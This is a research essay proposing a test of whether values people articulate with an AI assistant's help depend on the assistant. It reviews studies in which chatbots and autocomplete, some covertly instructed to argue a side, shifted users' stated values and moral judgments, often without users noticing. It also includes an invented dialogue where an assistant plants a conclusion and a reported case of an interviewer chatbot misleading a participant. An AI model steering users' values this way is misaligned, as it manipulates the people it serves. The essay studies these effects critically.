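# Testing whether the values people state with an AI's help depend on the helper

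## What is a helper-independence test, and why would anyone need one?

A helper-independence test is a proposed way to check whether the values a person states with an AI assistant's help depend on which assistant helped. The tester takes one person and one question about what matters to them, changes the helper, and compares the person's final answers. A "helper" is whatever assists someone in putting a value into words, a process called "articulation". The helper is usually an AI model together with its instructions, but it can also be a human interviewer or a printed questionnaire. The "stated value" is what the person says matters to them at the end of articulation.

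The test is a proposal that combines ideas from experiments on how AI systems influence opinion, survey methodology, measurement theory, and welfare economics, where economists have had to decide what to do when a person's choices contradict each other. No established protocol has this name, and no study appears to have run the whole design on the same people.

Dana has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they live now. After two weeks of trying and failing to decide, she asks an AI assistant to help her work out what matters most to her. Forty minutes later she types, "What matters most to me is the life we have here. The money comes second." She feels relieved, and she may well turn the job down because of what she wrote.

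The sentence is Dana's in that she typed it, but it is harder to say whether she had it in any form forty minutes earlier. The assistant chose the questions and their order, followed up on some of her remarks but not others, and supplied some of the vocabulary. A different assistant would have done all of this a bit differently, and Dana might then have typed something else.

### Is there anything in there?

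In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an article titled "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing a value out of someone, which is possible only if the value is already there. Schwarz (1994), in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*, describes the two positions that Fischhoff distinguished. Under a "philosophy of articulated values", people have well-formed preferences about nearly everything and retrieve them from memory when asked. Under a "philosophy of basic values", they have well-defined values only for a few familiar and important topics, and they construct their other preferences when asked, from whatever information they are considering at that moment.

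If Dana's answer changes with the wording of the question, someone who believes in articulated values concludes that the instrument is faulty and keeps revising it until the answer stays the same. Someone who believes in basic values expected the change, and thinks the researcher should help Dana construct a meaningful answer, for instance by drawing her attention to relevant facts.

Even a small change in how a question is presented can shift people's answers. Schwarz describes an experiment in which people rated how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 percent put themselves below the midpoint, compared with 13 percent when it ran from −5 to +5. The bottom was labeled "not at all successful" both times, but people took the label to mean a lack of outstanding achievements when it was next to a 0, and outright failure when it was next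 to a −5. The only helper here was the printed scale, and nobody argued with the participants or flattered them.

The fullest case for the second philosophy is Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, a review of some twenty-five years of experiments. The principle at stake is procedure invariance: a person's order of preference should not depend on the method used to find it out. Weighing works like this. Two objects come out in the same order on a pan balance and on a sliding scale. Preferences often don't, and the classic demonstration, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, used pairs of bets like this one:

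- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When people are asked to choose between them, they split about evenly. When they are asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 percent put the higher price on the long shot, and so do 87 percent of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Slovic's explanation is that people asked for a price focus on the amounts of money, so they start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards imprecisely, while people asked to choose focus more on the probabilities. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible artifacts, designed experiments to control for them, and still found the reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals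 in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Dana will decide about this job once, with none of these.

A study by Irwin and colleagues, which Slovic also reviews, is closer to a decision about a relationship than the casino study is, because it compared goods people associate with money to ones they consider nobler. Participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41 percent reversed their order in this way. The same thing could happen to Dana. An assistant that asks "which matters more to you?" invites her to give reasons, and the respectable ones mostly favor her partner, whereas "how big a raise would it take?" gets her thinking about salaries from the start.

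Slovic names jobs and careers among the decisions where people construct preferences and have no "master list" to read from. He is extrapolating from experiments about other things, though this seems reasonable. Dana surely knows without an assistant's help that she loves her partner and would like more money. But she may not have a way to weigh one against the other until she comes up with one in the conversation.

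Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), list three ways that questioning people who don't know what they want can go wrong. The questions can confuse them, which adds random error. They can hint at a correct answer, which adds systematic error. Or they can suggest that the person's opinion is clearer and more coherent than it is, which makes the answers too extreme. The third problem is easy to overlook in Dana's case. She might have come in leaning 55 to 45 towards staying and left with a statement that expresses no doubt.

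### Clarification and suggestion

If people construct their preferences while answering, every helper influences the result, so an assistant's influence alone is no reason to object to it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accept this in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. They compare people who design value surveys to architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is there. Slovic also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, that a doctor who lays out a patient's options helps construct the patient's preferences and should do so consciously and without dominating. MacLean offers no simple rule for telling help from domination.

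A change in a person's stated values is clarification if it brings out what they already cared about, or would settle on with adequate information and reflection. It is suggestion if it comes from the helper's own emphasis, wording or leaning. Dana does not need to have a finished preference already for a change to count as clarification, but there must be some fact about what she would settle on if she thought it through properly.

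Here are two invented conversations. In the first, Dana says she can't tell whether she wants a new job or only the raise. The assistant asks when she last had to choose between work and staying put. She says that four years ago she declined an offer from a firm abroad and was glad by the next morning. The assistant asks what is different this time, and she can think of nothing except the salary. It asks whether she would be tempted if the new job paid what she earns now. She says she wouldn't have answered their email. Then she writes, "What matters most to me is the life we have here. The money comes second."

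In the second, Dana opens the same way. The assistant replies that this is a difficult choice and that many people find, in hindsight, that relationships mattered more than pay. It asks what she would miss most if she left. Dana mentions the flat, their friends and Sunday mornings. "It sounds as though the life you two have built is at the heart of this," the assistant writes, "and the money is secondary." Dana reads that twice and answers, "Yes, that's exactly it." She then types the same sentence she typed in the first.

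The first conversation looks like clarification and the second like suggestion. In the second, the assistant stated the answer before Dana had said anything that pointed to it, asked only about what she would lose by leaving, and then presented the conclusion for her to approve. But she would have trouble noticing this, because in both conversations something vague became definite and the resulting sentence fitted everything she had just said. In the second, it fitted because the assistant's questions had drawn out only remarks consistent with it.

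Someone who reads both transcripts is better placed to judge than Dana, but less so than it seems. When asked about her last big choice, Dana happened to recall a refusal she was glad of. If she had recalled one she regretted, the first conversation might have gone the other way and looked just as careful. The second assistant may have been right about her by luck, since she might have settled on the same sentence after a month of honest thought.

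Waiting to see whether Dana sticks to her sentence doesn't settle the matter either. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments in which people thought about the digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they said they would pay for a bottle of wine. Such influences can also persist over a longer run of decisions, a pattern known as "coherent arbitrariness", in which the starting point is an accident but the later choices are consistent with it and with each other. So even if Dana's sentence came from the assistant, she could live by it for years.

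### Replacing the helper

Since neither the feeling of insight nor later consistency can separate the two, the remaining option is to change the suspected cause and look at what happens. Write V(p, h) for the value that person p states with helper h. The test then rests on a conditional:

If the stated value is the person's own, then V(p, h) ≈ V(p, h′) when another reasonable helper h′ takes the place of h.

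The difference between the two sides is the helper effect. This is procedure invariance again, with a change of helper replacing the switch between choosing and pricing in the casino. The formula uses ≈ rather than = because people's answers vary somewhat even when the same helper asks the same questions. A large helper effect is a reason to doubt that the stated value was Dana's own settled view, but a small one doesn't prove that it was, since both helpers could bias her answers in the same direction.

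There are three replacements to try:

- Another assistant. A different model takes Dana through the same decision, with whatever leanings its own training gave it.
- Another prompting style. The model stays the same and its instructions change, so that it asks only open questions, say, where before it offered her summaries to approve.
- No assistant. Dana writes her answer down alone. What she states this way is her unaided baseline.

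Each comparison varies something different. If Dana's answer stays the same with a new model but changes once the summaries stop, the summaries probably caused the change. If it stays the same in both cases but differs from what she writes alone, something the assisted conversations had in common influenced her, and that could as easily have been good information as pressure. But Dana can have her first conversation about this job only once, so the tester has to estimate at least one side of the comparison.

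If people form preferences while being questioned, as the constructive view holds, their answers will vary with the questioner, so one could object that everybody will fail the test. This is partly right. Slovic quotes David Krantz's suggestion that in some decisions "there exists nothing to be maximized", because a person's goals are too many and too different to put on one scale. If Dana were in that position, her answers would change from helper to helper even if none of them had misled her, and the correct report would be that she has not settled the question. But the objection can't be right in every case, because we can measure how much people's answers vary. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) holds that people build specific preferences out of more basic values, using cues from a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative",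 and that they have a better chance of learning what they want if they understand what is shaping their conclusions, which would include any effect of the helper.

### When a system learns from the answer

If Dana's answer affects only her, a suggestion may change one decision she makes. The stakes change when a machine uses her answer as data. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most work on aligning AI with human values treats preferences as basic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to those judgments and train the model to score well on it. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the reward function is fitted to a product of those reasons and values.

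Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that point and make the construction of values part of their method. They cite Fischhoff's article as a reason to use a dialogue. In their first study, 21 participants each taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behavior in a small grid world, where a blue agent picked apples among three gray agents, each with its own orchard. Each participant first commented on a few examples of the blue agent's behavior. A language model (GPT-3.5) then proposed a hypothesis about which features the participant was using and listed others they might consider. The participant said which of these mattered and why, then commented on further examples that the system was uncertain about.

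A language model then receives the entire conversation, including the system's own prompts and replies, as context. When shown a new piece of behavior, this model estimates the probabilities of the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful", and the more likely label is the reward. So the reward model's input includes whatever the helper proposed.

The method predicted participants' labels with a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, against 59 percent for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. Blair and colleagues also report, based on interviews after the first study, that the system's hypotheses and alternatives "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect. Some people refined their idea, some took up a new perspective, and at least one kept their original view.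 Blair and colleagues count this in favor of reflective dialogue.

They may be right, but the design can't show it, because participants labeled the 50 test scenarios after the dialogue. If the model had talked someone into caring about, say, whether the agent collects garbage before apples, that person would probably have labeled the scenarios accordingly, and the reward model, which used the same conversation, would have predicted the labels well. Suggestion would raise the accuracy score just as clarification would. The design also can't show how much of each definition of respect was particular to GPT-3.5, because no other model ran the dialogues. Randomly assigning participants to one of two dialogue models, and collecting some labels beforehand, would have given a first indication of how much the model influenced the definitions and labels.

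The same could happen to Dana on a larger scale. Suppose her assistant keeps the second conversation above and uses it for the next few years to decide which job openings to show her. That conversation includes the line about money being secondary, which the assistant wrote and Dana agreed to, so the assistant would stop showing her the jobs that might have changed her mind.

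## Does the assistant change the values people state?

An assistant can change the values people state, at least for a few minutes, even when its instructions forbid it to recommend anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest to testing helper independence. They randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the fourth read a fixed AI-written text. The three models had identical instructions, whereas Blair and colleagues had used only one model.

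### Three assistants, one set of instructions

Each participant completed three phases in one session of about half an hour. In each phase, they read a dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Phases 1 and 3 involved no AI. In phase 2, people in the assistant groups discussed the dilemma with their assistant before writing the advice, while the control group read the fixed text.

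Rahman and colleagues picked three dilemmas that set a person's own interests against their ties to other people. One, about a better-paid job in another city, is almost the same as Dana's. Another concerns an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who provides most of a disabled sibling's care has signed a lease two hours away. The researchers rotated the order of the dilemmas so that no phase depended on a single one.

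The instructions told each model, "You are a thinking partner helping the reader reason through what to recommend." They barred it from advocating values, recommending an action or settling the question, and they named no values. Participants began every conversation by clicking to send the same message, which asked for the main things worth weighing. They couldn't edit it, so they couldn't show a leaning at the start that the assistant might then have agreed with. After that they typed whatever they liked until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The screen didn't show which company's model they were talking to.

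Rahman and colleagues made the control text by having the same three models restate the facts and considerations already in each dilemma, then merging the results into one passage of about 350 words. The control group read it on the same screen, under the same "Thinking partner" label, but had no box to type in.

The questionnaire was the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed. It consists of 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split it into three sets of 19, one for each phase, after checking on 100 other people that the sets gave similar scores. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, and sorts them into four groups:

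- Openness to Change covers independence, new experiences and pleasure.
- Self-Enhancement covers achievement and power.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and conformity.
- Self-Transcendence covers concern for other people and the wider world.

Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement together make up "personal focus", and the other two make up "social focus". The main outcome was the difference between them:

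personal-focus score = (4 × Openness + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group, so the score is the average rating of the seven personal portraits minus the average rating of the ten social ones. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values. Rahman and colleagues also subtract each person's overall average from their ratings, because someone who answers mostly with 5s can have the same priorities as someone who answers mostly with 3s. This subtraction affects the four separate scores but not the difference between the personal and social averages.

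People's scores might drift simply because they keep answering questions about values, so the estimate of an assistant's influence takes out the control group's change:

shift = (assistant group's change since phase 1) − (control group's change since phase 1)

### What the conversations did

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. Right after phase 2, the three assistant groups had moved to the personal side.

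| Assistant | Shift relative to control, in scale points | Shift in standard deviations | Direction of the group's change on the value circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.429 | 0.51 | 300° |
| Claude | +0.384 | 0.46 | 298° |
| Gemini | +0.312 | 0.37 | 290° |

All three shifts were statistically significant. ChatGPT's figure is equivalent to the average participant rating three of the seven personal portraits one step higher than they otherwise would have, and changing nothing else.

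Most of the change was in Self-Enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Participants' unadjusted ratings for Self-Transcendence barely changed. If Dana reacted like the average participant, she would leave the conversation caring about her partner roughly as much as before and identifying more with people who want to get ahead.

In the last column of the table, 315° would be a turn straight towards personal focus. The three directions lie within 10.4 degrees of each other. When Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels for who had talked to which model, the gap was that small or smaller in 22 percent of shuffles, so the data fit a single common direction. The data don't locate that direction very precisely, because each of the three is uncertain by roughly 20 degrees either way.

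Someone who compared only the three assistants would have concluded that V(p, h) ≈ V(p, h′) on average, and would have missed that all three had changed the values people stated. A change common to all the helpers is a shared shift, and here only the control group revealed it.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift comes from the models. Audits have repeatedly found that commercial models express the priorities of Western, educated, rich populations, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Perhaps discussing a stranger's career for ten minutes makes people think about their own ambitions, whoever they are talking to. A group that discussed the dilemmas with a human under the same instructions would help separate the two explanations.

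A shared emphasis could arise because a model gives much the same response to people who express rather different thoughts. The researchers scored how similar texts were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. For a given dilemma, replies from the same model to different people scored 0.88 to 0.90, while the participants' own messages scored only 0.49 to 0.56.

Although people's values moved in the same direction, Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence in which values people put above which. They measured how far each participant's four-value profile was from the average of everyone else in their group. By phase 3, people in the assistant groups differed less than those in the control group in how strongly they favored some values over others. Participants' advice didn't converge either, even though they borrowed from their conversations. Their texts shared more words with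 their own assistant's messages than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. How much a person borrowed did not explain how far their values moved.

The shift faded quickly. After phase 3, the assistant groups' changes differed from those of the control group, which read the text, by between −0.062 and +0.083 points, and none of these differences was significant. But this doesn't mean everyone went back to where they started. About a third of the narrowing came from the control group, whose score rose by another 0.108 points while the others fell by 0.198 to 0.265. The assistant groups' profiles were still nearly 60 percent as far from their starting points as they had been in phase 2, though some of that distance will be noise.

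Participants also rated their assistant on seven scales, including trust, likeability and the quality of its responses. All three assistants scored above the midpoint on every scale. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far people's stated values moved, which was not statistically significant. A company would learn very little about whether a conversation had changed Dana's priorities by asking her how good it was.

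### How far this is from the full test

Each participant used only one assistant, so the experiment compares group averages, which can match even when individuals would have answered differently. Suppose ChatGPT strongly shifts the stated values of people who are unhappy at work, and Gemini strongly shifts those of people who have just had a child. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of people, the two averages would be the same, even though many participants would have stated different values with the other assistant.

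The agreement between the averages is also less solid than it looks. With 50 people per group, Rahman and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two assistants only if it was about 0.37 points or more, nearly as large as the whole effect. If one assistant moved people twice as far as another, say 0.4 points against 0.2, this experiment would probably not show it.

Another complication is that the control group also read AI-written text in phase 2, so the shifts measure what a conversation adds to reading such a text. Nobody in the experiment spent phase 2 without AI. The full effect of the assistants is larger than the table shows if the text itself pushed people towards personal focus, and smaller if it pushed them the other way.

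People in the assistant groups also spent longer on phase 2, at 12.4 to 13.7 minutes compared with 9.1 minutes in the control group, and they had to put their thoughts into words. The extra time and effort alone might have changed their answers, in which case some of the shift might even be people clarifying their values. Asking another group to write private notes for the same length of time would have been an easy way to check.

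Rahman and colleagues also had participants advise strangers, because they couldn't have equalized the stakes of people's own dilemmas. So we don't know whether Dana's stated values would shift more, because she is more involved, or less, because she has been thinking about the job for two weeks. The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift in values changed anyone's advice.

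### Writing assistants that take sides

An assistant can influence people much more openly than a thinking partner does, and in several studies researchers slanted the model on purpose. The largest of these is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Across its two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about a public issue, some of them with autocomplete suggestions.

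*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. GPT-3.5, instructed to favor testing, offered some of them phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing tab. One comparison group wrote without help. Another read the AI's arguments as a list before writing but got no suggestions. Afterwards, people who had written with the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who had written without help.

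The list moved people less than the suggestions did. Both groups saw the AI's case for testing, so new information, which might count as clarification, can't fully explain the suggestions' effect. Rahman and colleagues used their fixed text for a similar purpose, and in both experiments an interactive helper moved people further than fixed text did.

About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and they too ended up closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. This is only suggestive, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may already have differed from the unaided group.

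In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. People who received the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while the control group didn't move. Measuring opinions beforehand makes this stronger evidence about individuals than comparing two groups only afterwards.

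Few participants seem to have noticed the assistant's influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan adds that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it directly afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that neither step reduced the shift.

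*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that is consistent with this result. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write one that agreed with the assistant.

These are opinions about particular policies, and someone can change their mind about fracking without changing what they care about. But a system would learn from what people write. In an earlier version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that the attitudes people expressed in their writing moved towards the AI's position, as their survey answers did.

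### Chatbots with a moral agenda

Two other studies from 2026 look at moral judgments, which are closer to values, and both went back to participants two weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants rated how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each of four events, they discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After each of the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

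When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. That result comes from only 26 people, because the others had given no rating below the midpoint. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average among the 47 people who came back fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Ratings of the control events didn't change significantly.

Always arguing against the first rating makes the chatbot's effect hard to separate from chance. Someone who gives an event an 8 today will probably give it a somewhat lower number next time even if they talk to nobody, because extreme answers are partly chance. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where the ratings would have tended to drift anyway. The control events started at about 5.5 on average, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses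 ruled out this drift as the explanation. A comparison with control events that had equally extreme first ratings would settle the question.

It is fair to say that the effects lasted for the two weeks, but their tests don't support their claim that the effects also strengthened. The averages moved a little further, but the ratings right after the conversation and those at follow-up did not differ significantly.

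Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed GPT-4o to reason either as a deontologist, for whom some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or as a utilitarian, for whom the best act is the one with the best overall results. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. The discussions involved about 49 exchanges per person.

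Harming someone produces a better overall outcome in only half of the dilemmas. People who reject the harm in both halves score high on deontological inclination, while those who accept it only when it improves the overall outcome score high on utilitarian inclination. The two scores are separate, so one can rise without the other falling.

People moved toward the ethical theory of the model version they talked to. Among those who talked to the deontological version, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian version, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 two weeks later. These changes are large, since the scores had standard deviations of about 0.8 at the start.

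Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which fits the utilitarian score. But the deontological result looks weaker if we compare the two groups with each other, as a helper-independence test does. The groups' deontological scores were 0.90 points apart right after the conversations and 0.52 points apart two weeks later, so the gap shrank by more than 40 percent.

This first study had no group without AI, but a second study, of 274 people, did. It measured effects right after the conversations. The deontological model raised people's deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Lyu and colleagues then asked about eleven proposed policies, ranging from abortion rights to torturing terrorists, that the chatbots had no instructions to discuss. Statistical analysis linked the rise in deontological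 inclination to less willingness to vote for each one. This suggests that the chatbots influenced more than people's views on the dilemmas they had discussed, though this kind of analysis can't prove that the change in moral inclination caused the change in willingness to vote for the policies.

Some people resist a slanted helper. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people discuss US defense spending with a chatbot that framed the same budget facts in favor of cuts, in favor of increases, or neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction of the slant. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the pro-cuts chatbot hardened their position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the pro-increase one. The study is exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out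 or gave incomplete data, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the average shift can be small even when individuals move a long way in opposite directions.

### Size, duration and awareness

These studies used different scales and very different amounts of conversation, so their effects shouldn't be ranked by size, but we can look at how much difference it made to replace one helper with another. In the experiment with three commercial assistants, the largest gap between two of them right after the conversation was 0.14 standard deviations. The gap between the deontological and utilitarian versions of GPT-4o was 0.90 standard deviations on one score and 0.98 on the other. On this evidence, the instructions matter much more than which company made the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of instructions in ordinary use, because few people would choose an assistant that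 argues like a committed utilitarian twenty times in a row. Still, a tester who replaced ChatGPT with Claude and kept the same prompt would be varying what seems to be the less important factor.

The non-directive assistants also shifted people's stated values, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. These shifts are within the range that psychologists usually get when they set out to change people's value priorities, for example by asking them to give reasons why a value is important.

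The evidence doesn't quite show that neutral influence fades in minutes while slanted influence lasts for weeks, because the researchers measured duration in different ways. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new portraits in phase 3. Lyu and colleagues, like Teng and colleagues, asked again about the same cases people had discussed with the chatbot, so participants might simply have remembered their verdicts. Reported value priorities can stay changed for longer, since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. To test whether the slant makes the difference, researchers would have to ask the same questions after the same delay with both kinds of helper. There is no follow-up of neutral assistants beyond a single session, and the researchers measured only short-term effects of autocomplete.

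Nearly all the evidence on whether people notice an assistant's influence comes from the autocomplete experiments, where researchers asked participants directly and most denied any influence. Teng and colleagues infer that their participants were unaware because the participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. That is weak evidence, because a person can like a chatbot and still know it is trying to persuade them. Lyu and colleagues report no measure of awareness. Whether people notice any influence from neutral assistants is an open question, since none of the seven rating scales in Rahman and colleagues' experiment measured whether people thought the conversation had changed what they cared about.

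Dana typed her sentence at the end of the conversation, when the shift was largest in the experiment with neutral assistants. If she waits until the next day to answer the firm, any such influence may have worn off, but it would remain in any record her assistant saved.

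## What counts as reaching the same values?

The test compares V(p, h) with V(p, h′), so the tester needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Matching the words isn't enough, because the same words can mean different things. In the invented example, both of Dana's conversations ended with "What matters most to me is the life we have here. The money comes second." Suppose "the life we have here" means her life with her partner after the first conversation, and the flat, their friends and Sunday mornings after the second. If her partner then said he would be happy to move, she would take the job in the first case and turn it down in the second.

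Different words can also express the same value. Dana could say "I don't want him to give up his home for my career" or "our relationship comes before my salary," and mean by either that she will stay if her partner wants to stay and go if he is willing to go.

### Four records of one answer

A tester could record Dana's values as free text, a structured "values card", a questionnaire profile, or her choices in a set of cases.

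Free text lets Dana state her values in her own terms, and it is what an assistant would normally save. But whoever compares two texts has to do all the interpretation. Rahman and colleagues found that people borrow words from their assistant, so two statements may look different only because the assistants use different words.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the values card to reduce this ambiguity. It defines a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out anything that matters only as a means. For example, if you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for the two of you to reconnect, but only the intimacy reflects something you care about.

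A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things the person attends to. "Honesty" can lead to at least three different cards. One person attends to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener might misread them, and a third to whether their words feel true to who they are. Dana's two meanings would also give different cards, since one might list signs that either partner is giving up too much, and the other might list friends they can see without planning.

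Few people describe their values in this form unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 500 people, representative of the US in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and told the chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story about a time they had lived by the value, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. It then checked that the items mattered in themselves. A second prompt turned them into a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

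The interview produced a card for 97 percent of participants, but an interview with leading questions would do that too. Klingefjord and colleagues used one GPT-4 chatbot and report no comparison with another, so we don't know how many people would have received the same card from a different interviewer.

One transcript, published in full, gives some reason to wonder. The participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually offered a card under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging anyone to follow another religion would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, which was misleading, since the project collects cards to shape a model that everyone uses. After another round the participant said, "Yes but only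 with fellow Christians," and the chatbot, without offering a revised card, thanked them for submitting their value.

Klingefjord and colleagues' rule for deciding that two cards express the same value is more useful for testing whether values depend on the helper. Someone told to follow one card must attend to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other. The person who made one card must feel that the other fully captures what they care about. The cards must have roughly the same level of detail, and the people who made them would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight.

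This rule is needed for a larger process called Moral Graph Elicitation. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. If most of them agree, an arrow joins the two values' cards, and developers could train a model to follow the cards that rank highest. After duplicates were merged, the trial had 85 cards and 100 arrows between them. If the interviewer had nudged many people towards the same card, that card would look like a widely shared value.

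A questionnaire turns answers into numbers, which makes them much easier to compare. The full Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Rahman and colleagues split into three parts, gives scores for 19 values from three items each. But its items are about what Dana is like in general, and its categories are broad. Caring about her partner and caring about her friends would both raise the same score, the one for concern for people close to her, so the two meanings of her sentence might produce almost the same profile.

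A language model can also fill in the questionnaire for someone, which is tempting when a conversation is the only record. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people in their twenties who had chatted with a chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day's instructions asked for a casual conversation between friends and didn't mention values. A model then read each person's chats and answered all 57 items as it predicted the person would. Its answers matched people's own moderately well, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 preferred their own and five preferred the model's.

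If a model makes the same error with every transcript, the error cancels out when the tester compares two profiles of Dana. It doesn't cancel out if the model fills gaps with its own assumptions, because two short conversations with Dana could then yield similar profiles that the model had mostly made up. One participant noticed that on subjects he had never discussed, the model ranked technology and math higher and everything else lower. The five people who preferred the model's chart also show that people can recognize themselves in a profile that differs from the one they gave, so Dana's approval of two cards doesn't prove that the cards are the same.

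Asking Dana to choose between cases comes closest to measuring what she would do. The tester could ask whether she would take the job if her partner were happy to move, or if their closest friends were moving to the same city. The first question alone separates the two meanings of her sentence. But she could make the same choice twice for different reasons, and her choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

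Even a good interview may not show what someone would choose, so a tester may still need to present the cases. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model asked each of them ten questions, on themes such as fears and value conflicts, and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. Participants next chose what to do in 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices. Its accuracy was 40.0 percent with the complete transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants gave 40.7 percent.

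The interviews contained some information about people, since adding the follow-ups helped GPT-5 guess their self-reported personality types. But for 85 percent of the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, an auditing model found nothing in the transcript that set the person's choice apart from the alternatives. Two helpers could therefore get the same self-description from Dana without establishing what she would do. A test should probably record both a card and some choices, and its designers should say beforehand which of the two decides the result, so that they can't just report whichever one agrees.

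### Who compares the answers

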